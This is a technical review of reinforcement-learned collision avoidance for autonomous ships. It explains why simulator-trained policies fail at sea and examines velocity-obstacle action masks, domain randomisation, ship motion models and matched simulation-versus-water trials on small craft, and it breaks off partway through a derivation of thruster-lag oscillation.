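# Learned collision avoidance for autonomous ships: why policies trained in simulation fail at sea, and what velocity-obstacle action masks do about it

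## Learned collision avoidance and the gap between simulator and sea

Learned collision avoidance is the use of machine learning to steer a ship clear of other vessels, coastlines and fixed structures. Engineers let a program practise in a simulated sea until it learns a *policy*, a function that turns what the vessel observes into a steering or speed command, instead of writing out what the ship should do in each situation. They then install the policy on a real vessel. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Sim2Sea* that policies trained in even the most detailed simulators often fail on a physical vessel, which they attribute to small differences between simulation and reality in the vessel's motion, sensor noise and actuator delay.

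Older programs avoid collisions with hand-written rules or geometry, and Cui and colleagues regard these as a necessary safety baseline. The case for learning is that, according to Cui and colleagues, such programs become indecisive or overcautious when several ships meet at once, or when ships and breakwaters crowd the same water.

### How ships avoid one another today

On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch decides how to avoid collisions. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations, in *COLREG* (2026), requires a look-out by sight, hearing and "all available means". On a modern bridge, those means include radar, which measures the range and bearing of anything that reflects its pulses. They also include the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, though a boat without a transmitter does not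 appear on it. Charts show the coast, depths and restricted areas.

From successive positions the officer, or the bridge computer, works out the closest point of approach: how near two ships will come if neither changes course or speed, and when. *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* (2026), a survey still awaiting peer review, lists this distance and this time among the common measures of collision risk. Let p be the position of the target ship (the vessel to avoid) relative to the own ship (the vessel under control), and v its relative velocity. The time t and distance d are then

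t = −(p · v) / |v|²  and  d = |p + t v|.

Suppose the own ship steers north at 10 knots. A target ship lies 2 nautical miles to the east and 2.5 to the north, steering west at 10 knots. The formula gives a closest approach of about 0.35 nautical miles, or 650 metres, after 13.5 minutes, with the target passing ahead. If the target started half a nautical mile further south, the ships would collide after 12 minutes. The calculation holds only while both ships hold a constant course and speed.

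The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) settle who must act. IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*, a summary by the United Nations shipping agency, places the main encounters in Rules 13 to 15:

- **Head-on.** Two power-driven vessels on opposite or nearly opposite courses each turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side.
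- **Crossing.** The vessel that has the other on its own starboard side gives way and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead. In the example above that is the own ship.
- **Overtaking.** A vessel coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out to its side, keeps clear of the vessel ahead.

In a crossing or overtaking encounter, the ship that does not have to give way is the stand-on vessel, and its duty changes as the situation develops. Britannia P&I's *Collision Regulations* (2024), a marine insurer's set of posters, explains that it should at first keep its course and speed. It may act once it finds that the give-way vessel is not doing enough, and it must act when the give-way vessel alone can no longer avert a collision. The stand-on vessel therefore has to judge whether the other ship is following the rules. The rules also use terms such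 as "early" and "substantial" without giving distances or angles that a programmer could put into code. *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* points out that these terms depend on traffic geometry, vessel dynamics and professional judgement.

### One training episode

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Nobody shows the program the correct action; it acts, and it receives a score.

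One of Cui and colleagues' practice maps is a harbour 2,000 metres on a side, with a narrow opening in the breakwater, three fixed obstacles and three moving ones. An episode begins with the own ship somewhere in a departure area. At each step the policy receives an *observation*, assembled from a simulated chart, satellite position, AIS and radar. It picks an *action*, one of eighteen headings spaced evenly around the compass, about 20 degrees apart. The simulator moves the vessel towards that heading and returns a *reward*, which is positive for progress towards the goal, slightly negative for time spent and more negative for coming too near an obstacle. Reaching the goal earns a large bonus. Hitting something brings a large penalty and ends the episode, as does running out of the 750 permitted steps. The simulator checks the whole path the vessel sweeps between two steps, so a fast vessel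 cannot pass through a thin breakwater undetected.

If the vessel strikes the breakwater, the learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the choices that led there less probable, then resets the map with new obstacle routes and starts again. For every action taken, PPO estimates an advantage A, which is how much better the outcome was than predicted for that situation. It then adjusts the policy to maximise the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, raising a good action's probability or lowering a bad one's by more than 20 per cent in one update does not increase this average further. This keeps a few lucky or unlucky episodes from ruining the policy.

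Cui and colleagues treat the task as a *partially observed* decision problem because the policy must act without all the relevant information. The simulator holds the position and velocity of every obstacle, but the policy receives only what the simulated instruments would report. One snapshot cannot show whether a vessel sliding sideways is in a current or still carrying momentum from its last turn, so their policy takes in a run of recent observations instead of only the latest. The intentions of the other ships stay hidden no matter how many observations the policy receives.

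Policies are trained in simulation because an untrained policy steers more or less at random, needs collisions to learn from, and takes a lot of sailing to train. Meyer, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance*, trained for 1,157 episodes, or more than 4 million steps of 0.14 seconds. Eight parallel simulations on a laptop processor completed this training, equivalent to about six and a half days of continuous sailing, in 48 hours. Newer hardware allows much larger simulations. The simulator of Cui and colleagues advances 65,536 vessels through 50 commands in about 0.03 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

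### From sensor to rudder

A policy is one part of a ship's control system. On Cui and colleagues' 17-ton vessel, software converts readings from satellite positioning, AIS and marine radar into the format used in training. Once a second the policy issues a heading, at a fixed speed of 10 knots, so the vessel covers about 5 metres between decisions. A low-level PID controller, the usual industrial type, compares the requested heading with the actual one. It computes a correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and sends the result to the throttle and rudder. Other designs have fewer steps, such as that of Meyer and colleagues, in which the policy set thrust and rudder directly.

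The simulator has to reproduce the sea and every part of this chain except the policy, and errors can enter in several places.

A manoeuvring model predicts how forces from the hull, propeller and rudder change a ship's speed and heading. Its equations have the same form for many ships, but each hull has its own coefficients, which have to be measured or estimated. A ship with more inertia than its model will turn later than the simulated ship the policy was trained on.

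Rudders and engines respond to commands late and within limits. *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this behavior as a pure time delay between command and effect, which is simple to simulate but omits limits such as how fast a rudder can swing.

Currents carry a vessel off its intended course, and gusts and waves turn it. Some simulators model none of these effects.

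A simulator can give the policy the exact position and speed of every ship, but real sensors produce readings that contain errors, arrive only at intervals, and are sometimes missing.

The moving obstacles in the training maps of Cui and colleagues circulate on fixed routes at constant speed, whatever the own ship does. A real crew gives way or stands on, and may do either late. Training among obstacles that never react doesn't expose a policy to this behavior.

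The common remedy is *domain randomisation*: varying the simulator's currents, noise, delays or vessel properties during training so that the policy does not depend on one exact setting. Cui and colleagues draw a new main direction and peak strength for the current at the start of each episode. They then let the strength fluctuate between 80 and 100 per cent of that peak, with a small random disturbance on top, because currents near the shore tend to hold their direction for a while. *Cross-Platform Control* draws a new actuator delay for every episode and models the current ν as a random process that keeps drifting back towards zero:

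dν = −λ ν dt + σ dW.

Here λ sets how quickly a disturbance dies away, and σ sets the size of the random pushes dW. Each value of the current is therefore close to the one before it, which is more realistic than drawing a new random number at each step. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026) starts each run with the vessel already drifting and adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree to its heading readings. It introduces wind gradually, up to 5 metres a second in one task and 7 in the other, and adds waves only after 64,000 training steps, so that the policy learns to steer before the weather worsens.

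Randomisation covers only what somebody thought to vary, within the range they chose. None of these examples varies how the crews of other ships behave.

### Measuring the gap

Writers on the subject use "sim-to-real gap" loosely, sometimes for the physical differences just listed and sometimes for the loss of performance that follows from them. Here it has the second meaning, as a number. Take one metric, such as the time to reach the goal or the smallest distance to an obstacle. Run the same n tasks in the simulator and on the water, measure the metric in the same way both times, and average the absolute differences:

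gap = (1/n) Σ |mᵢ(simulator) − mᵢ(sea)|.

The absolute value matters because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. If a vessel finishes one route 10 seconds faster at sea than in simulation and another 10 seconds slower, the plain average difference is zero, even though the simulator was wrong by 10 seconds both times. It also matters that both settings use the same measurements. Collision figures are not comparable if the simulator counts any contact as a collision while the sea trial counts only an operator's intervention.

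Few studies pair simulated trials with matching field trials. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) compared 210 of each for a small craft that collects floating waste. The gap between the two sets of results measures how far to trust the simulated results. Whether the policy is safe has to be assessed separately, since a policy that hits the breakwater equally often in both settings has a collision gap of zero.

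*Zero-shot transfer* means running the policy on the real vessel with no further training there. It is the strictest test of a simulator because the policy cannot correct at sea what it learned wrongly in simulation. The term does not imply that the trial succeeded.

### Two meanings of "safe exploration"

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions to learn what they lead to. An action mask can make exploration safer by setting the probability of forbidden actions to zero. In *Sim2Sea*, the mask blocks headings that would soon lead to a collision. Cui and colleagues present it as a means of "safe and efficient exploration", though safety and efficiency are separate goals.

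During training, the mask's benefit is faster learning rather than safety, since a collision in a simulator harms nobody and only forces a reset. Episodes no longer end early on obvious mistakes, so the policy gets more practice on the harder part of the task. However, PPO adjusts a policy according to the actions it tried, and a masked policy never tries the forbidden headings, so it doesn't learn directly why they are bad. If the mask is removed after training, the policy may well choose one of them.

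At sea, a policy in zero-shot transfer no longer learns or explores, and collisions are real. The same mask becomes a last check on the policy's commands, and its value depends on whether its prediction of the next few seconds is right for this vessel in this water. Because it acts between the policy and the low-level controller, it can block a heading but cannot control how the vessel moves while turning to a heading it allowed. Faster learning in the simulator is therefore no evidence that the mask protects the vessel at sea, where Cui and colleagues credit it with "only partial protection".

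### What the early simulation studies expected

The first researchers to apply PPO to this task were optimistic about moving from simulation to real water. Meyer and colleagues gave their simulated vessel 225 range sensors and a path to follow through fixed circular obstacles, on a sea without wind, waves or current. A single weight set the balance between keeping to the path and avoiding obstacles. With all the weight on the path, the vessel reached its goal in 87 of 100 test episodes and strayed 22 metres from the path on average. At the most cautious setting, it succeeded in all 100 and strayed 81 metres. A hundred successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent, even in these calm simulated conditions. Meyer and colleagues nonetheless expected a "relatively straightforward transition" to a real environment, because lidar, radar and sonar are readily available.

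A year later, Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues added moving ships and wrote the COLREGs into the reward (*COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). They trained the policy on an artificial map and tested it on a digital copy of the Trondheim Fjord in Norway, with traffic rebuilt from ten days of AIS records. In simple head-on tests, the own ship turned to starboard as Rule 14 requires. In crossings, it passed behind the target ship where it reasonably could, but crossed ahead, with a good margin, when the target approached at more than 45 degrees.

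The policy steered through the small islands of Froan without difficulty when alone, but after meeting another ship in a narrow passage it tended to get lost looking for a way around. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to the training map, where the own ship could always sail around a circular obstacle. The policy therefore failed even in simulation, when it was moved to a new map with the same vessel model, perfect sensors and flat sea.

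The study argued that its method could transfer to a real ship because the equations of motion keep the same form from one vessel to the next and only the coefficients change, so if a policy can handle a 1.255-metre model ship, a full-sized one should be manageable too. This argument supports retraining the method with another vessel's coefficients, but gives much less support to the idea that a policy trained on one set of coefficients will work with another, as it must whenever the simulator's coefficients are wrong. The simulator also supplied the velocities of the other ships directly. The study acknowledges that a real vessel would have to estimate them from sensor data, and leaves that to later work.

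Neither study tested a policy on a real vessel, although the second concluded that its results showed "great promise" for use on one. Six years later, *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation*, which draws on 121 references, still says that the evidence comes mostly from simulation and that full-scale vessel trials are limited.

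## Simulator comparisons: which parts of the simulated sea matter

The value of evidence from simulation depends on what the simulator computes and leaves out. Researchers also use simulators to test transfer inexpensively, by training a policy in one simulated sea and then running it in another with conditions absent from its training.

### The equations of motion

A ship simulator uses the vessel's speed, heading and commands to calculate the forces on the hull and where the vessel will be a fraction of a second later, then repeats the calculation. Cui and colleagues use the MMG model, named after the Maneuvering Modeling Group, as their main model. It has three degrees of freedom: forward speed u (surge), sideways speed v (sway) and turning rate r (yaw). A dot over a variable marks its rate of change.

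m(u̇ − vr) = X_H + X_P + X_R

m(v̇ + ur) = Y_H + Y_P + Y_R

I_z ṙ = N_H + N_P + N_R

Here m is the vessel's mass and I_z its moment of inertia, or resistance to turning. X stands for forward forces, Y for sideways forces and N for turning moments. The subscripts show whether each comes from the water on the hull (H), the propeller (P) or the rudder (R).

The products vr and ur appear because the model measures speed along the ship's own axes, which turn with the ship. A 17-ton boat travelling at 10 knots and turning at 5 degrees a second needs a sideways force of about 7.6 kilonewtons to follow the curve. The hull has to slide outwards through the water to generate that force, and the coefficients inside Y_H determine how far it slides. If the coefficients are wrong, the simulated boat turns more tightly or more widely than the real one.

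The Nomoto model, which the simulator offers as a simpler option, keeps only the turn. In its usual first-order form it is

T ṙ + r = K δ,

where δ is the rudder angle, K sets the final turning rate for a given rudder angle, and T sets how long the ship takes to approach that rate. Take a boat with K = 0.5 per second and T = 2 seconds, on a straight course. With 10 degrees of rudder it settles at 5 degrees a second, and after 5 seconds it has turned about 16 degrees. If T is really 4 seconds, it has turned only 11 degrees in the same time, during which a boat at 10 knots covers 26 metres.

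The Nomoto model has two coefficients, which are easy to fit from a short trial. But it leaves out sideways slide and loss of speed in a turn, and its coefficients hold only near the speed at which they were measured. A third option in the simulator, a lightweight kinematic model, moves the vessel without computing forces.

Cui and colleagues publish no coefficients for their 17-ton vessel and describe no trials to measure them. The vessel has twin jet propulsion, but the equations have terms for a propeller and a rudder. Cui and colleagues do not explain how those terms represent the jets.

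### Waves, shallow water and nearby hulls

A model with three degrees of freedom treats the sea as flat, so waves cannot make the vessel heave, roll or pitch. Lesy, Herremans and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* for their open-source simulator of ports and inland waterways. They argue that vertical motion is negligible in sheltered water and that a model with six degrees of freedom has too many coefficients to determine without extensive experiments.

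Lazouski, Sheltraw and colleagues (2026) did build such a model, and their experience supports the second argument. *ASTRA* simulates the BlueBoat, a small twin-hulled research craft, in waves. At each time step, the program estimates how much of each hull is underwater and applies an upward force equal to the weight of the water displaced, so the boat rolls when a wave lifts one side more than the other. They used field data to set the damping for forward motion and turning, but chose the damping for sideways and vertical motion, roll and pitch by hand. In still water, the simulated boat came upright from an 8-degree tilt without overshooting, as calculations from the hull shape predicted. Because nobody had measured the real boat's roll, they treat this as a test of the program's consistency and don't claim that the motion is realistic.

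Waves turn the vessel and tilt its sensors. A flat-water simulator leaves out both effects, and one with guessed roll damping may get both wrong.

The effects of shallow water are easier to add if the coefficients exist. A ship generally turns more sluggishly close to the seabed than in deep water. ASVSim includes a correction for this, which Lesy and colleagues consider suitable when the ship's draft is at most 80 per cent of the water depth. They supply it for one of their four vessels, a full-scale cargo ship.

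Nearby banks and ships change the forces on a hull. When a ship passes close to a bank, the water between them speeds up and its pressure falls, which draws the stern towards the bank and can swing the bow away. Two ships passing close together push and pull on each other in a similar way. In the MMG equations above, the hull forces depend only on u, v and r, so a given motion produces the same forces 5 metres from a breakwater as in open sea. The missing effects are strongest for large, deep ships in narrow channels and may be small for a 17-ton boat, but they occur at close quarters, where a collision-avoidance policy has the least room for error.

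### Speed, collisions and current in Sim2Sea

Cui and colleagues built their simulator to run quickly. A single program updates every vessel in every copy of the map at once. On a graphics processor, it finished their 65,536-vessel benchmark in 0.028 seconds. The slowest baseline, which ran on a server's central processor and split the work differently, took 20.4 seconds, more than 700 times as long.

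Much of that figure comes from the choice of baseline. On the same central processor, the better program takes 0.5 seconds, which is 40 times faster, and the graphics processor makes it another 18 times faster. The benchmark also covers only vessel motion, whereas training has to draw a map image for the policy and update its network. Cui and colleagues ran eight environments in parallel when they trained versions of the policy with one component removed, so those experiments do not show how much the extra speed improves a policy.

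The simulator first sorts objects into grid cells and compares only neighbours, which limits the work of its swept-path collision check. For a round obstacle, let q be its position relative to the own ship at the start of the step, and w the change in that position during the step. The closest approach is the smallest value of |q + s w| for s between 0 and 1, and the two collide if this is less than their combined radius. Two boats closing at 30 knots cover 15 metres in a second. If their combined radius is 5 metres, a program that checked their positions only once a second could miss a direct hit and reward the policy for sailing through an obstacle.

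As a formula, the simulated current is

v_current = A f(t) d_main + ε d_random(t).

Here A is the peak strength, d_main the main direction, f(t) the fluctuation in strength and ε the size of the random disturbance. Even a modest current matters at the speed of the trials. A cross-current of 0.5 metres a second carries a vessel 30 metres sideways in a minute if the policy does not correct for it.

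Position does not appear in this equation, so the current is the same everywhere on the map. In a real harbour mouth, a vessel can pass from a strong cross-current into slack water behind the breakwater within its own length, so its bow and stern are briefly in different flows. Training never includes this, even on the harbour map. Cui and colleagues do not publish the range of A, so we cannot tell whether the currents in their sea trials were within the range used in training. They also randomise observations and the transmission of commands, but describe no randomised wind or waves.

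### Traffic that never reacts

Cui and colleagues kept their moving obstacles on fixed loops for simplicity. ASVSim gives each moving vessel a random speed and heading. Meyer and colleagues replayed recorded AIS traffic in the Trondheim Fjord, so those vessels cannot respond to the own ship. In all three simulators, only the own ship avoids other vessels.

A policy trained in such traffic may learn lessons that are wrong under the COLREGs. It may learn that a target ship never gives way, and make detours that puzzle a real crew. It may also learn that a target never turns towards it, and pass too close.

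Constant-speed traffic also makes methods based on velocity obstacles look better than they are. A *velocity obstacle* is the set of own-ship velocities that lead to a collision if both vessels hold course and speed, and the Sim2Sea mask uses it to decide which headings to block. A target ship on a constant-speed loop holds course and speed except when it turns at a waypoint, so the simulator rarely produces cases where the mask wrongly predicts the other ship's motion.

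The Sim2Sea simulator can run many controlled vessels on one map, and Cui and colleagues name multi-agent tasks as future work. Other ships steered by policies would react, but checking whether they react as crews do would require records of real encounters.

### Tests in unfamiliar channels

In *Robust Collision Avoidance for ASVs Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Sim2Real Methods*, Han, Park and Woo (2025) tested policies in simulated conditions left out of training. They trained the policies to steer a small catamaran between fixed obstacles using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They used TD3, a learning algorithm that produces continuous steering and speed commands and trains two separate estimates of each action's value to avoid overestimating it.

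Han and colleagues trained the policy without wind or current. For domain randomisation, they varied the start and goal and added errors to the lidar, position, heading and commands. They combined this with a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly difficult levels. The policy moved up a level once it had succeeded in more than 90 per cent of the last 1,000 episodes and its success rate had levelled off.

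They then ran 1,000 episodes in each of two new channels, with currents of up to 0.2 metres a second and winds of up to 5 metres a second in random directions. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Controller | 50-metre-wide channel | 40-metre-wide channel |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 with curriculum and randomisation | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| Plain TD3 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| TD3 with curriculum only | 85.8 | 82.6 |
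| Velocity-obstacle controller | 79.4 | 74.0 |

The combined method failed about half as often as plain TD3. Each figure comes from 1,000 episodes, so sampling error would rarely exceed 3 percentage points, and the difference between these policies is probably real. The paper does not report how much results vary between policies trained from scratch with the same method.

It is harder to say which ingredient helped. The curriculum alone did worse than plain TD3. Randomisation alone produced no usable policy in 70,000 training episodes, so Han and colleagues could not test it. They conclude that the curriculum keeps learning stable enough for randomisation to work. The combined policy leaves more room around obstacles than the policy trained with the curriculum alone, which suggests how randomisation helps. A policy that has learned to allow for errors in its position keeps a margin, and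 that margin also protects the ship when a current absent from training pushes it sideways.

The comparison with the velocity-obstacle controller is less fair. That controller ran at a fixed 2 metres a second, while the learned policies could slow down. Its safety margin around each obstacle was also only 1 metre, and a current of 0.2 metres a second can carry the vessel across that in 5 seconds unless the controller corrects its course. This version of the classical method performed badly in drift, but a larger margin or variable speed might have changed the ranking.

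The tests also changed the map, the number of obstacles, the distance between waypoints, the wind and the current together. There was no run on the new maps without wind and current, so it is unclear how much of the remaining failure they caused. The ship model stayed the same throughout, so the policies never had to control a boat that responded to its propellers differently from the one they were trained on. Han and colleagues did not run a sea trial and plan to measure their real vessel's dynamics before attempting one.

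An agent trained in ASVSim did much worse on its own test. Lesy and colleagues trained it to steer a simulated passenger ferry through randomly generated port channels with four buoys and two moving vessels. Over 250 episodes in 25 channels it had not seen, it reached the goal in 57.2 per cent and collided in the other 42.8 per cent. Its success rate had levelled off at about 60 per cent during training, so unfamiliar channels were not the main problem.

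Lesy and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to obstacles that appeared directly in front of the ferry or very close to it. The agent controlled only a rear thruster and could not reverse. They had also restricted the thruster's angle to a narrow band around straight ahead, to prevent unstable steering. If they are right, the agent could not have avoided a collision in some episodes, and the collision rate depends on how the program places obstacles as well as on the agent's skill. The explanation is plausible but untested. Counting the episodes in which no permitted command could have avoided the obstacle would settle it, as would repeating the experiment with reverse thrust or a bow thruster, which Lesy and colleagues suggest for later work.

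The 57.2 and 94.8 per cent figures are weak evidence of which method is better, because the vessels, obstacles, controls and rules for placing obstacles all differ.

### Fidelity or randomisation

Researchers disagree about what to prioritise in a simulator. Some favour *system identification*, which means measuring how the real vessel responds and adjusting the simulator to match. Others prefer a cruder simulator that runs fast and varies its conditions widely, arguing that no model of the sea will ever be exact and that a policy benefits more from extra practice. ASVSim, which renders realistic camera images, illustrates how detail can slow training. Its training experiment ran in real time without parallel copies, and a single run of 5,000 episodes took about 42 hours.

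The best-known experiment favouring crude simulation used a robot on land. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) trained policies to guide Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, through an office lobby. Some policies learned in detailed simulations that computed the forces on the legs 240 times a second. Others learned in a simulation without such physics, which moved the robot to wherever the commanded velocity would take it. On the real robot, the policy trained without physics succeeded in all 15 trials, while those trained with detailed physics in two simulators succeeded in 40 and 67 per cent.

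Truong and colleagues offer two explanations: policies trained with detailed physics learned the quirks of that physics, and they had less practice. In a simulated comparison on another legged robot, the cruder simulator produced about 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one produced 50 million in seven days. Because the groups differed in both respects, the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from inaccurate physics and how much from lack of practice.

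Truong and colleagues also did some system identification. They recorded 6,000 differences between the velocity they commanded and the velocity Spot reached, and added errors of that size to the crude simulation. The resulting policies took more direct routes. The approach that worked best therefore combined a simple model with a small amount of real data.

How far this carries over to ships depends on the low-level controller that carries out the policy's commands. Truong and colleagues assume a reliable one and accept that tasks without one need detailed physics. The Sim2Sea vessel also has one, a PID controller. But Spot moved at no more than half a metre a second and could stop almost at once, whereas a 17-ton boat at 10 knots needs several seconds to turn to a new heading and slides sideways as it does. A simulator that turned the boat instantly would teach the policy to turn too late.

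A newer study, *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID*, compared ways of setting up the simulator for a BlueBoat about a metre long, then tested the resulting policies on a river without further training. The baseline used coefficients calculated directly from short trials of the real boat. For the second version, the researchers replayed the recorded thruster commands in 256 parallel simulations, and a search algorithm adjusted the coefficients by up to 30 per cent until the simulated boat followed the recorded tracks. A third version kept these fitted values but randomised them by up to 30 per cent instead of 10.

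The fitted simulator reduced the typical error in holding position in the current from 1.074 metres to 0.388, but wider randomisation raised it again to 0.643. In path following, fitting made almost no difference, with an error of 0.417 metres against 0.423, while wider randomisation increased it to 0.549. Each version had only three runs following the path and four holding position, so the smaller differences may be chance. All the runs were in calm weather with nothing to avoid.

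All the versions used some randomisation, including simulated wind and waves, so the experiment compares a narrow range of randomisation with a wide one, not fitting alone with randomisation alone. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* recommends measuring the vessel's properties and keeping heavy randomisation for disturbances that nobody can measure in advance, such as wind and water.

The study's fitted coefficients depend on the simulator as well as the vessel. The search raised the boat's yaw inertia from 4.86 to 6.31 kg·m², about as far as the 30 per cent limit allowed, and the increase compensated for forces that the simulator lacked. Lazouski and colleagues, an overlapping group at the same university, fitted the same type of boat to a model that omits the water a hull carries along as it accelerates. Their linear yaw-damping coefficient was 2.46, while the other study calculated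 6.38 and then adjusted it to 4.48. Differences in equipment and trials may explain part of this gap, but copying a coefficient fitted in one simulator into another can still make the simulated boat less accurate.

### What a second simulator cannot show

Some researchers test a policy in a second simulator before trying it on the water. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Methodology for Reducing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) trained its policies in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator, then tested them in Gazebo, a separate robot simulator set up with measurements of the real boat. This was to check whether the policies worked outside the simulator they were trained in. Field trials followed with a 36-kilogram twin-hulled craft.

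In the study by Truong and colleagues, one policy trained with detailed physics succeeded in 49.8 per cent of episodes in the simulator it was trained in, but in 22.3 per cent in another. The task was the same in both, so the policy had come to rely on details of the first simulator.

Success in a second simulator is weaker evidence than failure, because the two simulators can share the same omissions. If both treat the sea as flat, a policy can pass in both without being tested in waves. If other ships hold their course in both, neither tests how the policy responds to a crew that gives way late. A thruster that delivers less force than commanded, or a radar that loses a target, affects the result only if somebody has noticed the problem and programmed it in. The second simulator tests the policy only against the differences between the two simulators, and the real sea may differ from both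 in the same direction.

Simulated scores can even rank policies in the wrong order. Truong and colleagues trained two policies with detailed physics, which succeeded in 60 and 20 per cent of trials in a digital copy of the office lobby. On the real robot in the real lobby, the first policy's success rate fell to 40 per cent and the second's rose to 67. Each policy had only 15 real trials, so the exact figures are uncertain.

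*Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* reports a similar result from the river. It also tested a policy from a simulator fitted to a single zigzag manoeuvre instead of four separate ones. This policy earned training rewards comparable to those of the others, but on the real boat it missed a turn and was typically 2.9 metres from the path, about seven times as far as the policy from the fully fitted simulator.

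## Matched trials in simulation and on the water with small craft

Matched trials, which repeat the same tasks in a simulator and on real water, are the most direct measure of the sim-to-real gap. They are slow because somebody has to launch a boat and repeat every run. The fullest results come from a single craft, the Kingfisher, a 1.35-metre, 36-kilogram catamaran that steers by running its two thrusters at different power.

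### An overshoot on the water

Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, trained a policy to drive the Kingfisher over floating rubbish and catch it in a net between the hulls. The task included no obstacles. The policy's inputs were the boat's speed and turning rate and the distance and direction of the target. It set the power of each thruster directly, without a PID controller.

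They compared it with model predictive control (MPC), a standard engineering method. An MPC controller uses equations of the vessel's motion to predict the next few seconds, searches for the sequence of commands with the best predicted result, applies the first command and starts again. In this case it predicted three seconds ahead and repeated the process 20 times a second.

On the water, both controllers first drove the unmodified boat. Batista and colleagues then fixed a 4-kilogram weight to its right side and towed a net of water bottles off-centre, which pulled the boat to one side. The time needed per metre rose by 14 per cent for the policy and 15 per cent for MPC. The policy kept the straighter course, with an average detour under load of 0.16 metres, against 0.78 for MPC. But its energy use rose by 27 per cent, against only 9 per cent for MPC, which left the two using almost the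 same amount. The MPC controller used a simplified model of drag and could not estimate the load, so the comparison is weak evidence about more adaptive versions of the method.

The policy had trouble with targets that were close but at a wide angle from the bow, which require the boat to turn almost on the spot. It swung past them much more on the water than in simulation. The cause could have been the model of the water, the boat's inertia or the thrusters. Batista and colleagues could not separate these using recordings of the boat's movement, because all three affect how it turns.

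When somebody drove the boat by hand, the propellers audibly changed speed some time after the command. This delay led Batista and colleagues to connect an oscilloscope to the output of the boat's microcontroller, a proprietary unit that passes commands to the motors. They found that the microcontroller limited how much a command could change from one update to the next, so going from full reverse (−1) to full ahead (+1) took about two seconds. The simulator had no such limit.

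Domain randomisation did not make up for the omission. Training varied thruster force by up to 50 per cent, far more than it varied most of the hull coefficients, but varying the force does not train a policy to handle a delay in thrust.

### Training with and without the limit

Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier then tested the explanation in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation*. They trained a new policy with the measured limit added to the simulator, and a second under the same settings but without the limit.

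Both policies were trained in one simulator, and the matched tests were run in another, Gazebo, and on the real boat. Each test condition had the same 15 targets, placed 3, 6 and 9 metres away at five bearings up to 30 degrees either side of the bow. The targets were virtual, even on the water. Software calculated where the boat's camera would have seen a bottle and passed that position to the policy, so differences in lighting or image recognition could not affect the comparison. A run succeeded if the boat came within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach.

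The 14 conditions gave 210 runs in simulation and 210 on the water. The table shows simulation results before each slash and on-water results after it. Excess rotation is the total change of heading beyond the turn needed to face the target, so a boat that swings from side to side scores high. Energy is the sum of the thruster commands per metre of distance to the target.

| Condition | Successes out of 15 | Excess rotation (radians) | Energy |
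|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the limit, no disturbance | 15 / 15 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 32.5 / 32.9 |
| Same policy, position data 100 ms late | 15 / 15 | 0.31 / 0.21 | 31.3 / 32.9 |
| Trained without the limit | 14 / 11 | 2.22 / 2.15 | 58.5 / 64.4 |
| Trained without the limit, data 100 ms late | 10 / 9 | 2.31 / 2.06 | 60.4 / 64.0 |
| Right thruster at half command | 15 / 14 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 52.2 / 53.1 |
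| Payload of 5.2 kg, 20 cm off-centre | 15 / 15 | 0.34 / 0.25 | 39.1 / 42.1 |
| Target position off by up to 50 pixels | 15 / 15 | 0.50 / 0.36 | 32.5 / 33.6 |
| Strong combined disturbance | 15 / 15 | 1.04 / 0.63 | 57.1 / 54.9 |

On the water, the policy trained without the limit turned through an extra 123 degrees (2.15 radians) on its way to a target that was never more than 30 degrees off the bow, and its energy use nearly doubled. The policy trained with the limit turned through an extra 10 degrees.

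The oscillation was just as bad in simulation, because Gazebo included the limit too. The rise from about 0.2 to more than 2 radians is therefore a difference between two policies. For this condition, the results in Gazebo and on the water differed by only 0.07 radians, so Gazebo predicted the bad behaviour correctly. The harmful mismatch was between the boat and the training simulator, which had no limit.

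The published gaps may also be slightly too small. The study defines a gap using absolute differences, but the published figure for each condition equals the plain difference between the two averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. Gaps calculated target by target would be at least as large.

None of the 15 targets was both close and at a wide angle off the bow, so the trials did not test the turn on the spot that first exposed the problem. The perfect score of the policy trained with the limit therefore does not establish that it can make this turn without overshooting.

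### Why a late thruster makes the boat swing

Suppose the boat is turning right at 20 degrees a second, with the left thruster at +1 and the right at −1. The policy then reverses both commands to stop the turn.

In a simulator without the limit, the turning force changes direction at once and the boat starts to slow. On the real boat, the thrusters need two seconds to change over. For the first second they still push the boat into the turn, though less and less. For the next second they push against it, more and more. If the thrusters are equally strong in both directions and drag is ignored, the two effects cancel. With r₀ as the turning rate at the start and α as the turning acceleration at full power, the turning rate after t seconds is

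r(t) = r₀ + α(t − t²/2), for t between 0 and 2.

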